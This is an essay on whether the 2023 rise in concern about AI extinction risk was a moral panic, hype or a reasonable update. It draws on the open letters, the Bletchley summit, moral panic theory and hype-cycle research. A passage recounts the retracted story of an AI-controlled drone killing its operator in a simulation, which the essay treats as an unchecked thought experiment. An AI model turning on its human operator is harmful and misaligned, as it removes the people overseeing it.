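# Moral panic, hype or warranted concern: how to read the 2023 surge in attention to AI risk

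## The 2023 surge in concern about AI and the rival readings of it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A fairly small number of philosophers, computer scientists and donors had worried about it for years before most people heard of it. Public, press and government attention to catastrophic AI risk then rose very fast between November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and the end of 2023. People still disagree about how to understand this 2023 surge. Some call it a moral panic, meaning widespread alarm out of proportion to the actual danger. Others attribute it to hype, or to attention that drew more attention. Others again think it was a reasonable response to new evidence about what machines could do.

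### What happened, November 2022 to November 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but incorrect answers, and said it ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. The company expected little interest. According to an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would try the tool in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT passed a million users within five days.

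In Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt recalls that journalists wrote about copyright in AI-made images and students cheating on essays before they wrote about extinction. She places the turning point in February 2023, when Microsoft and Google launched rival chatbots and the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's.

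The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, published the first of the year's two big open letters. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, and Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, and policymakers would set up regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers liable for harm and pay for safety research. In its *FAQs about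 FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or a halt to the use of systems already on the market.

Early signers named in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI. More than 1,000 people signed in March, and the institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

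On 1 May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's chatbots, had left Google. Hinton had once thought that machines might need up to 50 years to outsmart people. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*, he now tentatively estimated 5 to 20 years. In a tweet quoted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), he denied that he had left to criticise the company and wrote that he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google".

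On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the second open letter, a single sentence stating that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It included no call for a pause, a law or a regulator. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in an interview excerpted by The Living Library that the center chose the word "extinction", even though many of those involved had other worries too, because "existential risk" can mean many things to many people.

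Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed the statement by the day it was published. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, are also on the list, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

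Governments followed in the autumn. On 1 and 2 November, the United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to each country and meet again in 2024. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and it sets no limit on training. The British government also launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, and told Parliament that the summit had produced plans for a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio.

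### Four readings

Those who see a moral panic argue that alarm about extinction went well beyond the evidence of harm, and that identifiable people worked to spread it. Weiss-Blatt, who holds this view, describes a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that had received half a billion dollars since 2014 from organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. She also describes a press in which each outlet tried to outdo the last.

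The hype cycle reading starts with the technology's promoters. Expectations of a new technology, both hopeful and fearful, rise beyond what it can do, collapse, and later settle near its real usefulness. On this reading, the extinction warnings were part of the rise in fearful expectations. Bareis covers the rise in *Ask Me Anything!*, using company websites, blog entries and newspaper interviews to trace how ChatGPT "got hyped into being".

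An attention bubble can form without anyone promoting it, because people talk about a danger when others are talking about it. Once that feedback stops, the talk dies away. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, came close to this view when she compared the warnings to ghost stories, which are contagious. Her remark comes from a June 2023 article by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, which OODA Loop summarised.

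Warranted updating means changing a belief about as much as new evidence justifies. On this reading, systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed that AI was advancing faster than most people had assumed, so people were right to worry more. Hinton is the best-known example. He said he changed his mind because of the progress he had seen over the previous five years.

People with very different interests have used the moral panic label. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen likened the fear to a moral panic in a manifesto, which *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* (Guzman, 2023) reported on 6 June. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) uses the same term to criticise the industry. They argue that the chief alarmists are the executives and investors of the AI companies, who advertise a product's power when they warn that it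 could destroy civilisation. This version of the panic reading overlaps with the hype reading. In Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders likewise wrote of "hype about hypothetical existential risks", though they attributed it to AI safety researchers and a wealthy technology elite as well.

The marketing explanation is somewhat plausible for Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who run companies that sell AI. It is much less plausible for Hinton, who quit his job at such a company, or for the professors on the Center for AI Safety's list who have nothing to sell. A company can also profit from a warning that is true. Knowing who gains from a claim is a reason to check it more carefully, but it doesn't settle how likely the catastrophe is.

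### Attention, belief and policy response

Much of the argument about 2023 goes wrong because the word "surge" covers attention, belief and policy response. Attention is how much people talked, wrote and read about catastrophic AI risk. Belief is how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Policy response is what governments and companies did about the risk, or what campaigners wanted them to do.

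Attention and belief need not move together, as the open letters show. Weiss-Blatt points out that many who signed the pause letter did not think AI posed an existential risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers. They could use the letter for this because it raised propaganda and lost jobs in the same paragraph as loss of control over civilisation. Counting every signature as support for the extinction thesis would therefore overstate that support. The extinction statement suggests the opposite error, undercounting people who were worried but had not said so. The Center for AI Safety explained in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that people could find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make the growing number of worried experts common knowledge. If that was true, some of the attention in May 2023 came from people saying in public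 what they had already thought in private, and belief may hardly have changed on the day attention jumped.

The release of ChatGPT could similarly justify a large change of mind in one person and almost none in another. Someone who had never used a language model learned a great deal that winter about what one could do. An engineer at OpenAI, where the underlying model had existed for most of the year, learned mainly that the public liked it.

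The warranted updating reading can also be right that the risks had grown without making extinction an urgent priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) took this position in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the extinction statement. They accepted that the year's leap in capabilities had brought new risks, perhaps including a higher probability that some future system would wipe out humanity. But they argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories really thought that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. Since most signatories presumably thought the danger was further off, they argued, the harms AI was already causing should come first, along with the misuse of AI by people who want wealth and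 power.

This argument depends on distant dangers being less urgent, which is not always true. If a safeguard takes twenty years to develop, a danger twenty years away is urgent now. Lazar and colleagues partly allow for this, since they want institutions that would deal with present harms and prepare for later ones. Whether or not their ranking is correct, someone can agree with Hinton that the risk went up and still think the Center for AI Safety asked for the wrong thing.

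Other critics disputed the belief itself. A philosopher writing in The Conversation in 2023 called the catastrophic worries "overblown and misdirected", arguing that AI was nowhere near able to do damage on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. This argument is about AI's capabilities, so the amount of press coverage is not evidence for or against it.

### Why more than one reading can be true

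Attention to a risk can overshoot even when the underlying belief is sound. Suppose that in 2022 careful people put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 2 per cent, and that the new systems justified raising it to 4. The estimate would have doubled but remained small. Newspapers might print fifty times as many articles, since editors respond to novelty, famous names and what other newspapers are printing. If coverage later fell, a researcher who counted articles would find a bubble, even though 4 per cent had been the right estimate all along.

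For the same reason, a fall in attention does little to show that the worry was mistaken. In Freethink's *The AI vibe shift*, the essayist Rohit Krishnan describes how the mood later moved from doom to something more familiar and manageable. We would expect that shift under the hype cycle and attention bubble readings, but it also happens when people get used to a risk that has not gone away. A new rise in attention does not prove the worry right either. When alarm about an AI apocalypse spread again in 2026, Fortune (2026) suggested that part of the cause might be an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a self-reinforcing process in which a danger seems more likely the more often people hear about it.

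Moral panic and warranted updating contradict each other only if they describe the same belief in the same people, because one person's estimate cannot be both far too high and about right. But researchers who follow the technology closely might have raised their estimates by a sensible amount while newspapers and some politicians reacted out of all proportion, or the public might have stayed calm while a few campaigners panicked.

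The literary scholar Tyler Austin Harper holds a mixed view of this kind. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) describes fears of human extinction as coming in short, intense spikes that fade as people absorb whatever set them off. Some came from bad or misread science, while others, such as the waves of nuclear dread during the Cold War, rested on real threats. Harper thinks the 2020s are another such panic, but also wants well-funded government programmes and international cooperation to deal with AI.

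## Moral panic theory and its criteria

Most people who called the 2023 reaction to AI a moral panic meant only that it was an overreaction. In sociology the term has a narrower meaning, which comes mainly from Stanley Cohen's study of teenage disorder at English seaside resorts in the 1960s. Later sociologists turned his account into a list of criteria, and others adapted it to new technologies. Nearly all of these versions include a judgement that people reacted more strongly than the danger justified. That judgement is very hard to make about a catastrophe that has not happened, though it is fairly easy to make about past damage such as the broken deckchairs at the resorts.

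### Cohen's account of the Mods and Rockers

Mods and Rockers were two British youth subcultures. Mods tended to ride scooters and dress smartly, while Rockers rode motorbikes and wore leather. Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, traces the panic about them to Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England, at Easter 1964. The weekend was cold and wet. Shopkeepers had few customers, and bored teenagers heard rumours that some cafés and bars were refusing to serve them. Groups began scuffling and throwing stones. Some broke windows and wrecked beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. The police arrested 97 people, 24 of whom faced charges. Cohen accepted that the two days had been unpleasant and at times frightening.

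On the Monday, every national newspaper except The Times carried a leading report on the trouble in Clacton. The Daily Telegraph's headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". Cohen calls this early coverage the "inventory", a term from research on how people take stock after a disaster. He compared the coverage with court records, the local press and eyewitness accounts, and found it grossly exaggerated. Local authorities put the damage at £513 in Clacton and £100 to £400 in each of three resorts that had trouble at Whitsun, seven weeks later. Only about a tenth of the Clacton offenders faced charges involving violence, while other charges concerned half a pint of petrol and an ice cream.

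Newspapers also predicted that the trouble would return. Television reporters asked teenagers about their plans for the next bank holiday, and newspapers ran stories even when a resort stayed quiet, as in the Daily Mirror headline "Hastings – Without Them". The word "Mod", and then the scooter and the fur-collared anorak, came to stand for delinquency. One paper headlined a report of an accident unrelated to the disturbances "Mod Dead In Sea". Through this symbolism the Mods and Rockers became folk devils, which Cohen defines as "visible reminders of what we should not be".

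*Moral Panic Analysis* (2008), by the media scholar Chas Critcher, divides Cohen's general definition into six steps. First, a threat emerges and the media present it in stereotyped form. Then editors, bishops, politicians and other moral entrepreneurs take a stand against it. At Clacton this began within two days, when newspapers reported that the Home Secretary was "being urged" to act, usually without saying by whom.

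Experts then offer diagnoses and remedies. The press moved from describing the Mods and Rockers to explaining their motives, and called the crowd "drunk with notoriety". Some people had already seen the Teddy Boys, followers of an earlier youth style, as a distinct personality type, and someone had announced drugs that would calm them and make them cooperate with treatment.

Control measures come after the experts. Police, magistrates and politicians had learned from the press what to look for, and some of it was wrong. A boy at Margate told the court he would pay his £75 fine by cheque, and the story spread as proof that fines could not hurt these rich young people. Three days later he admitted that he had no bank account, but Cohen still heard the story at a magistrates' conference in 1968. According to Critcher, Parliament strengthened a drugs law that was already on its way and introduced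 another on criminal damage, though Cohen thought such measures were as much a ritual as a way to solve the problem.

In the last step, the condition disappears, sinks from view or gets worse. By 1965 families were coming to Brighton to watch the Mods and Rockers, with children on their parents' shoulders. In the introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen suggests that panics may end because people get bored, the fashion changes, campaigners raise too many false alarms or the danger comes to nothing. People may also accept the information and absorb it into ordinary life.

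Cohen also expected the reaction to make the behaviour worse. Some evidence supports this. At Clacton, the rivalry between Londoners and local youths had mattered more than the division between Mods and Rockers, which later hardened partly because of the publicity. By 2002, however, he considered this link between panics and folk devils the weakest part of the book. He also stressed that calling something a moral panic implies that people exaggerated its extent or importance, either in itself or compared with more serious problems. It does not mean that the thing never happened or that the reaction is pure fantasy.

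### The five criteria

A checklist is easier to apply to a new case than a sequence of events. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, a book first published in 1994, define a moral panic as a scare about a real or supposed threat from people whom a society blames for endangering its values and way of life. They use five criteria:

- Concern: people worry more than before about the behaviour of some group and its consequences. Polls, press coverage and lobbying are the usual evidence.
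- Hostility: people treat that group as an enemy of respectable society, which makes its members folk devils.
- Consensus: society as a whole, or a sizeable part of it, agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault. Organised opposition can still exist.
- Disproportionality: public concern is greater than the objective harm would justify.
- Volatility: the panic erupts suddenly and subsides quickly, although the same issue may return later.

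Concern about catastrophic AI risk clearly rose in 2023, but the evidence for consensus is mixed. Governments at Bletchley agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not agree about extinction, and Meta's leaders did not sign the statement on extinction risk. Whether the concern was volatile depends on how quickly it rose and on what happened after 2023.

Hostility is the hardest of the five criteria to find, because it is unclear who the folk devil was. An AI system is not a social group whose misconduct people can condemn. The companies that built the systems are a group, but the heads of three of them signed the extinction statement, and governments invited the industry to help with the response. This differs from the panic at Clacton, where nobody consulted the Rockers about public order. The lack of a clear folk devil would be a serious problem for Goode (2008), who finds it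 difficult, in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, to imagine a moral panic without one.

In *On the concept of moral panic*, the sociologist David Garland (2008) says the five criteria leave out two things that were essential to Cohen: the moral side of the reaction, including a good deal of soul-searching, and a belief that the behaviour is a symptom of something wider. People in a moral panic say "It's not just this", as Garland puts it, and connect the incident to a decline in authority, family life or some other valued order. The pause letter linked loss of control over AI to propaganda and lost jobs, but the extinction statement warned of a danger to people's lives, which someone can fear without believing that society has lost its morals.

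### Who drives a panic

Goode and Ben-Yehuda compare three explanations of how panics start. In the grassroots explanation, ordinary people are already anxious, and the media and politicians give their anxiety an outlet. In the elite-engineered explanation, powerful people stir up fear about an issue they know is exaggerated, to distract from problems they cannot or will not solve. In the interest-group explanation, panics start at the middle levels of power and status, with groups such as professional bodies, religious groups and campaigning organisations. Critcher reports that Goode and Ben-Yehuda think elites matter little, and that the most effective panics combine popular feeling with agitation from these middle-level groups.

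A campaign about missing children in the United States shows how the two can combine. After a stranger abducted and murdered a boy named Adam Walsh in Florida in 1981, his parents became prominent activists. Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million American children vanished or were abducted each year, and polls in the mid-1980s found widespread worry about child safety. Congress created a national system for recording missing persons in 1982 and a National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 1984. From 1985 the media began to criticize the inflated figures and attention declined, but the institutions remained. Critcher uses a study of the episode by the sociologist Joel Best, who did not call it a moral panic, although it fits the pattern closely.

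Each explanation of the 2023 surge would need different evidence. The view that AI executives warned of extinction to advertise their products resembles the elite-engineered model, although the motive is different. Under that model, proving it would require showing both that the warnings helped the companies and that the executives privately thought the danger exaggerated. Weiss-Blatt's account of a network of organisations funded by effective altruists is an interest-group explanation. It requires evidence that those organisations changed what journalists and officials did, rather than just supplying quotations for stories that would have run anyway. A grassroots explanation would need signs that the public was worried before the open letters appeared.

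Cohen sees the media as often starting moral panics, while in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's model they mostly pass on other people's claims. Which account better fits 2023 depends partly on the order of events. Roose published his conversation with Microsoft's chatbot in February, before either open letter, so at least one journalist was producing alarm himself as well as passing it on.

### Technopanics and the Sisyphean cycle

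Alice Marwick, a communication scholar, adapted the theory to digital media in a 2008 article, *To Catch a Predator? The MySpace Moral Panic*, about American fears that sexual predators were finding children through the social network MySpace. A technopanic, in her definition, concerns a new medium, treats young people's use of it as pathological, and leads to attempts to control either the young users or the companies that make the product. She compared the fears about MySpace with those about online pornography in the 1990s. In both cases legislators proposed restrictions on the internet in the name of protecting children, while research gave a much less frightening picture than the press did.

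Marwick's definition of a technopanic fits the early worries about ChatGPT better than the later ones. Schools feared that pupils would use it to write their essays, which was a worry about a new medium and what young people did with it, and some schools banned it. The later worry about human extinction has no particular connection with young people. Counting both as one technopanic would therefore combine reactions to different things, and evidence that teachers overreacted to cheating would have no bearing on Hinton's fears.

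In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben asked why these alarms keep coming back and described a cycle with four stages. In the first, panic creation, people notice that a new technology has become common, often among children, and assume that it must change everyone who uses it. In the second, political outsourcing, politicians pass the question to scientists, which lets them respond without yet having to decide anything. In the third, scientists reinvent the wheel, because they have little general theory about how technologies affect people and so start again with basic questions that earlier researchers asked about radio or television. In the fourth, there is no progress, because good evidence arrives too slowly to guide policy. A newer technology takes over the public's attention, and the cycle starts again.

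Orben wrote mainly about research on screens and adolescents, and her complaint was largely that science accumulates slowly. The cycle she describes can occur even when the original worry is correct. At the Bletchley summit, governments backed a scientific report and Britain launched an institute to test models. This resembles the cycle's political outsourcing, but a government facing a real and poorly understood danger would also commission a report. The later stages are more informative. If researchers develop methods for testing AI systems that carry over from one generation of models to the next, they will have escaped the cycle, which on Orben's account researchers studying video games and social media failed to do.

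### Measuring disproportion

Goode and Ben-Yehuda look for several signs that a reaction is out of proportion. Campaigners may exaggerate or invent figures, as they did with missing children. People may also worry about one danger while ignoring another that does as much harm or more. In the United States, "road rage" attracted more public concern than crashes involving alcohol, though it killed a couple of dozen drivers a year and those crashes killed about 16,000 people. A third sign is that concern rises when the problem has not grown. Between 1937 and 1950, a dozen American states and the District of Columbia passed special laws against "sexual psychopaths", but neither the fear nor the laws followed a rise in sex crimes in any of these places.

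These signs depend on having something to count. AI has not caused human extinction, so there are no cases to compare with campaigners' claims. Ranking extinction against AI's present harms, as Lazar and colleagues did, requires estimating how likely extinction is, which is the point in dispute. As for change over time, AI systems became much more capable between 2020 and 2023, so a rise in concern over those years accompanied at least some real change, unlike the sexual psychopath laws.

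Goode adds some signs of a moral panic that an observer can recognize without counting anything. People pass on atrocity stories that turn out to be false, or present the worst outcomes as typical. They use words such as "epidemic", "plague" and "scourge". Politicians propose to suspend ordinary constitutional protections, and activists with other causes join in. Goode's example is LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called it the greatest threat facing the country, worse than the Vietnam war. In 1967 the journal Science published a weak study suggesting that the drug damaged chromosomes. The study made news across the country, while a careful refutation in 1971 got far less attention.

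At least one story from 2023 fits the first of these clues. In June, news outlets reported that an AI-controlled American military drone had killed its human operator in a simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force, who had told the story at a conference, then said that he had misspoken and that it was only a thought experiment. Journalists had repeated a dramatic claim without checking it. This is good evidence of poor reporting, but it isn't evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. The clue about alarming language is weaker still in this case, because dramatic words are a sign of exaggeration only if a milder description would be more accurate, and the signatories literally meant "extinction".

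The criminologist P. A. J. Waddington made the best-known attack on disproportionality in 1986, in *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (reprinted as Waddington, 1995). He criticised *Policing the Crisis* (1978), in which Stuart Hall and colleagues argued that British alarm about mugging in the early 1970s was a moral panic. They had used official statistics to show that street crime was not getting dramatically worse. Waddington objected that they confused rates of change with increments of change. If robberies rise from 1,000 to 1,500 in one year and to 2,100 the next, the growth rate falls from 50 to 40 per cent, but the yearly increase grows from 500 robberies to 600. Someone who looked only at the rate could conclude that the problem was easing.

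Waddington also objected more generally to the contrast Hall and colleagues drew between the panic and a "sober, realistic appraisal". Without a standard of proportion, nobody can say where the appraisal stops and the panic starts. Goode replied that critics of this kind contradict themselves by claiming both that concern and harm cannot be compared and that the concern was a reasonable response to the harm. Those two claims do conflict, but a critic can consistently say that there is no agreed standard and that Hall and colleagues' figures do not support them even by the standard they chose. Goode's reply therefore doesn't remove the need for a standard.

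In his own 2002 answer, Cohen admitted that there is no universal measuring rod and that numbers cannot settle what something means to people or how wrong it is, but he insisted that some cases are clear. If the evidence showed that about 200 people a year gained asylum in Britain on false grounds, a newspaper that described the country as flooded with bogus asylum seekers would be exaggerating. This seems right, and a reader can check many statements about AI in the same way, such as what a particular chatbot did or how many experts signed a letter. The method doesn't help much with the central claim of 2023, because there is no comparable figure to check it against.

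Garland points out that measurement is difficult because the threat is often only potential. His example is the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which seemed to meet all five criteria. Some months later, several leading experts on moral panics, including Goode, declined to call it one. Garland thinks they were mainly unwilling to belittle people's grief. They also had a practical reason for caution, since nobody yet knew how likely further attacks were. Other writers did call the reaction a moral panic once fears had subsided.

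Knowing the outcome does not fully settle whether a fear was excessive. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated about a quarter of the population before abandoning the programme as unnecessary. Goode and Ben-Yehuda list this among fears that went too far, along with the "Y2K" fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. But a pandemic with a one in ten chance of happening will usually not happen, and preparing for it may still have been sensible. Programmers had spent years repairing software before 2000, so the concern may partly explain why Y2K did little damage. If AI causes no catastrophe by 2050, people could still disagree about whether the concern in 2023 was excessive.

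Garland also points out that sociologists call too much reaction "moral panic" and too little "denial", but have no established term for a reaction that is about right. Anyone who says that people overreacted must have some idea of a suitable reaction, but few writers say what it is. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books about exaggerated fears, set out to show that concern about child pornography on the internet was also exaggerated. He found a great deal of such material, much of it worse than he had imagined, and ended up trying to raise concern. His case shows that a researcher who starts with the moral panic framework can still reach the opposite conclusion if there is evidence to examine.

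### Fears of a risk society

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck uses the term "risk society" for a society preoccupied with hazards that its own industry and technology produce. In a 2001 article, *Moral Panic versus the Risk Society*, Sheldon Ungar argued that fears of such hazards, including nuclear and environmental accidents, do not follow the pattern of classic moral panics. In a passage that Garland quotes, Ungar writes that moral panics are usually about "the moral failings of dispossessed groups", while risk society issues involve "diverse interest groups contending over relatively intractable scientific claims".

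The difference affects several of the criteria. Teenagers on a beach could do little about what the newspapers wrote, but a chemical company or a nuclear operator has lawyers, press officers and scientists. It can contest an accusation or blame someone else, which makes consensus harder to reach. The public cannot easily check who is right. There is also no reason to expect the fear to fade permanently, since a new accident or discovery can revive it at any time.

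Catastrophic AI risk resembles these issues much more than it resembles the Mods and Rockers. The developers are among the richest companies in the world, and the dispute is over technical questions about what future systems will be able to do. If Ungar is right, finding no folk devil and no consensus in 2023 would be a reason to call the concern about AI a risk dispute, but not to think it well founded, because people can exaggerate the danger from a power station too. A drop in attention would also be weaker evidence of a panic, since a release or an accident could revive the concern. It is odd on either account that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a warning about the technology they were building, since nuclear operators generally tell people that their reactors are safe.

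Garland and Cohen both think the line between moral panics and risk disputes can blur. Cohen did not count the British alarm over "mad cow disease" as a moral panic, because people saw it mainly as a technical matter. By contrast, many people treated AIDS from the beginning as a judgement on gay men. Cohen describes how arguments about risk can move from the hazard to the methods for assessing it, and then to the character of the people making the claims and their right to make them. Much of the 2023 argument about AI took this last form. The folk devils were industry executives for Luccioni and LaCroix, and campaigners and their donors for Weiss-Blatt.

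## Hype cycles, attention cycles and cascades

A moral panic usually needs a folk devil, someone to blame, but alarm can also spread without one, when companies talk up a technology or when people treat other people's worry as evidence. Most writers on hype try to explain enthusiasm, so it isn't clear how well their models fit a warning of extinction. Models of public attention and of cascades fit alarm more easily, because they don't depend on anyone selling anything.

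### Gartner's hype cycle

The research firm Gartner introduced its hype cycle in 1995 to help businesses decide when to adopt a new technology. It is a curve showing how much attention a technology gets as it matures. Gartner divides it into five phases:

- Innovation trigger: a possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product.
- Peak of inflated expectations: the publicity produces some success stories and many failures.
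- Trough of disillusionment: interest fades as trials disappoint, and some producers fail.
- Slope of enlightenment: companies learn what the technology is good for, and better versions appear.
- Plateau of productivity: mainstream use takes off.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) explain in *Semantic Web And Software Agents* that the curve combines two others. One is a bell-shaped curve of expectations, which rises as people catch excitement from each other and falls as they discover the technology's limits. The other is an S-shaped curve of maturity, since a technology usually improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose excitement contributes 80 points of attention in year two, 20 in year five and none in year ten, while usefulness contributes 5, 15 and 60. The totals are 85, 35 and 60, which gives a peak, a trough and a plateau. If usefulness had already reached 60 in year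 five, that year's total would have been 80, so a technology that improves fast enough can avoid the trough.

Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, a report for the firm's clients, wrote that at the peak almost nobody has adopted the technology and any products work poorly. This describes ChatGPT poorly, since people took it up within days. But they allowed for "fast-runner" technologies, such as instant messaging, whose use takes off before the peak or along with it, and for technologies that take twenty years to complete the cycle or become obsolete partway through. They classed AI as a "phoenix", a technology that repeatedly goes through enthusiasm and disillusionment. With so many variations, almost any history will fit some version of the curve, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model is right.

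Arie Rip, who studies science and technology policy, called the hype cycle a "folk theory". *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006), a blog post on his work, quotes his description of such theories as based on some experience "but not necessarily systematically checked". Rip's *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006) adds that they grow out of people's everyday work and guide what they do next. An investor who expects a trough may wait for prices to fall, whether or not the curve is accurate. *Technology hypes*, by Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, summarises Rip's complaint that the hype cycle lacks empirical validation, has a weak theoretical basis and uses a scientific-looking chart that lends authority to claims about the future.

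Researchers who checked Gartner's hype cycle have mostly been critical. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) followed 46 technologies through the firm's energy reports from 2003 to 2009. For three of them, including tidal and solar power, it compared Gartner's assessments with counts of news articles and online searches. The paper strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the firm to adopt an explicit mathematical model. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for the pattern in Gartner's own databases and found mismatches. A review of the firm's emerging technology charts from 2000 to 2016, quoted in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle. The review suggested that the curve seems right because people misremember how successful technologies arrived.

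Some evidence does support the hype cycle model. Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, cites a study of 151 emerging technologies in which most went through all five phases, but adds that few researchers have tested the model systematically with real-time data. Testing it is difficult partly because someone has to decide which phase a technology is in. Gartner's analysts decide this by consensus, so a study that relied on their placements would partly be measuring their opinions.

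The hype cycle explains only one kind of alarm well. The "negative hype" on Linden and Fenn's chart is bad press about products that failed, whereas people who warned of extinction in 2023 feared that AI would work too well. Their fear belongs at the peak of the cycle, with the other high expectations, and should fade with the enthusiasm if the products disappoint. If products keep improving and alarm keeps rising, the hype cycle is the wrong explanation.

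Rip also noticed that experts can be wrong about how frightened other people are. According to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, he found that people working in nanotechnology thought the public was much more afraid than surveys showed. Many of them worried that a film of Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* would cause a major backlash. Anyone who says that the public panicked about AI without having asked the public could be making the same mistake.

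### Promises, fears and criti-hype

Sociologists of expectations study how predictions about a technology can affect its development. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises give a venture momentum when it needs investment but nobody has yet shown that its technology is useful. Researchers in this field call expectations "performative", meaning that stating them changes what people do. Nerlich (2017) quotes an early article that uses the word to describe how expectations attract other people's interest.

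Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that promises turn into requirements. Audétat (2022) explains how this cycle works in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*. A promise makes a project credible for a while, which brings in money and gives researchers room to work. Eventually they have to produce results, which can fall well short of the promise as long as they persuade funders to pay for another round. Without convincing results, the money usually stops, although some fields stay in favour for years without delivering.

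Audétat gives an example from physics. In the late 1980s, researchers working on high-temperature superconductors were short of money and hoped publicity would help them bargain with funding agencies. The sociologist Ulrike Felt compared press coverage in four countries. American newspapers ran stories about technological dreams and competition with Japan. Swiss, German and Austrian papers kept more to the technical details, even though a Zurich laboratory had made an important discovery. Felt linked the difference to American universities' greater need for public support. Her study shows that scientists, as well as journalists, can have reasons to exaggerate.

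Fear can attract money and allies in the same way. Audétat writes that a vision of the future becomes more compelling to funders as it becomes more popular, whether the popularity comes from enthusiasm or concern. One of his examples is the physicist Leo Szilard, who read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about atomic bombs and later warned that such a weapon had to be built before the Nazis built one. The fear helped to mobilise people, and the bomb did turn out to be possible. Warnings about AI could likewise help safety researchers or AI companies raise money, whether or not the warnings were correct.

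In *Notes on Hype*, the communication scholar Devon Powers (2012) defines hype more narrowly, as "a state of anticipation generated through the circulation of promotion" that results in a crisis of value. Her examples include the Black Kids, an American band that music blogs and then newspapers acclaimed in 2007 on the basis of four recorded songs. A leading music-industry blog soon demanded an end to the hype because the band could not live up to it. Bareis, whose study of chatbots builds on this definition, puts more weight on exaggeration and on the people who profit from it.

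Powers counts a message as promotion if it seems to promote something, even if nobody intended it to. A warning that AI might outwit humanity could count, since it advertises how capable the product is. But she also says hype begins as positive information, often from official sources, and turns sour as it circulates. That fits a company's announcement of a powerful new model much better than it fits Hinton's warnings after he left Google. Powers also points out that calling something hype implies that other people have fallen for a sales pitch.

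It is harder to say when a fear of extinction would have its crisis of value, because it has no equivalent of an album's release date. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the term "deep hype" for promises about artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can. He argues that because the promised change lies in a vague future, almost nobody can check it now, so the excitement can last much longer than usual. He includes existential risk, since investors who say they are protecting humanity's future can present a gamble as a moral duty. But the same difficulty of checking makes it hard for critics to show that a claim about the distant future is exaggerated.

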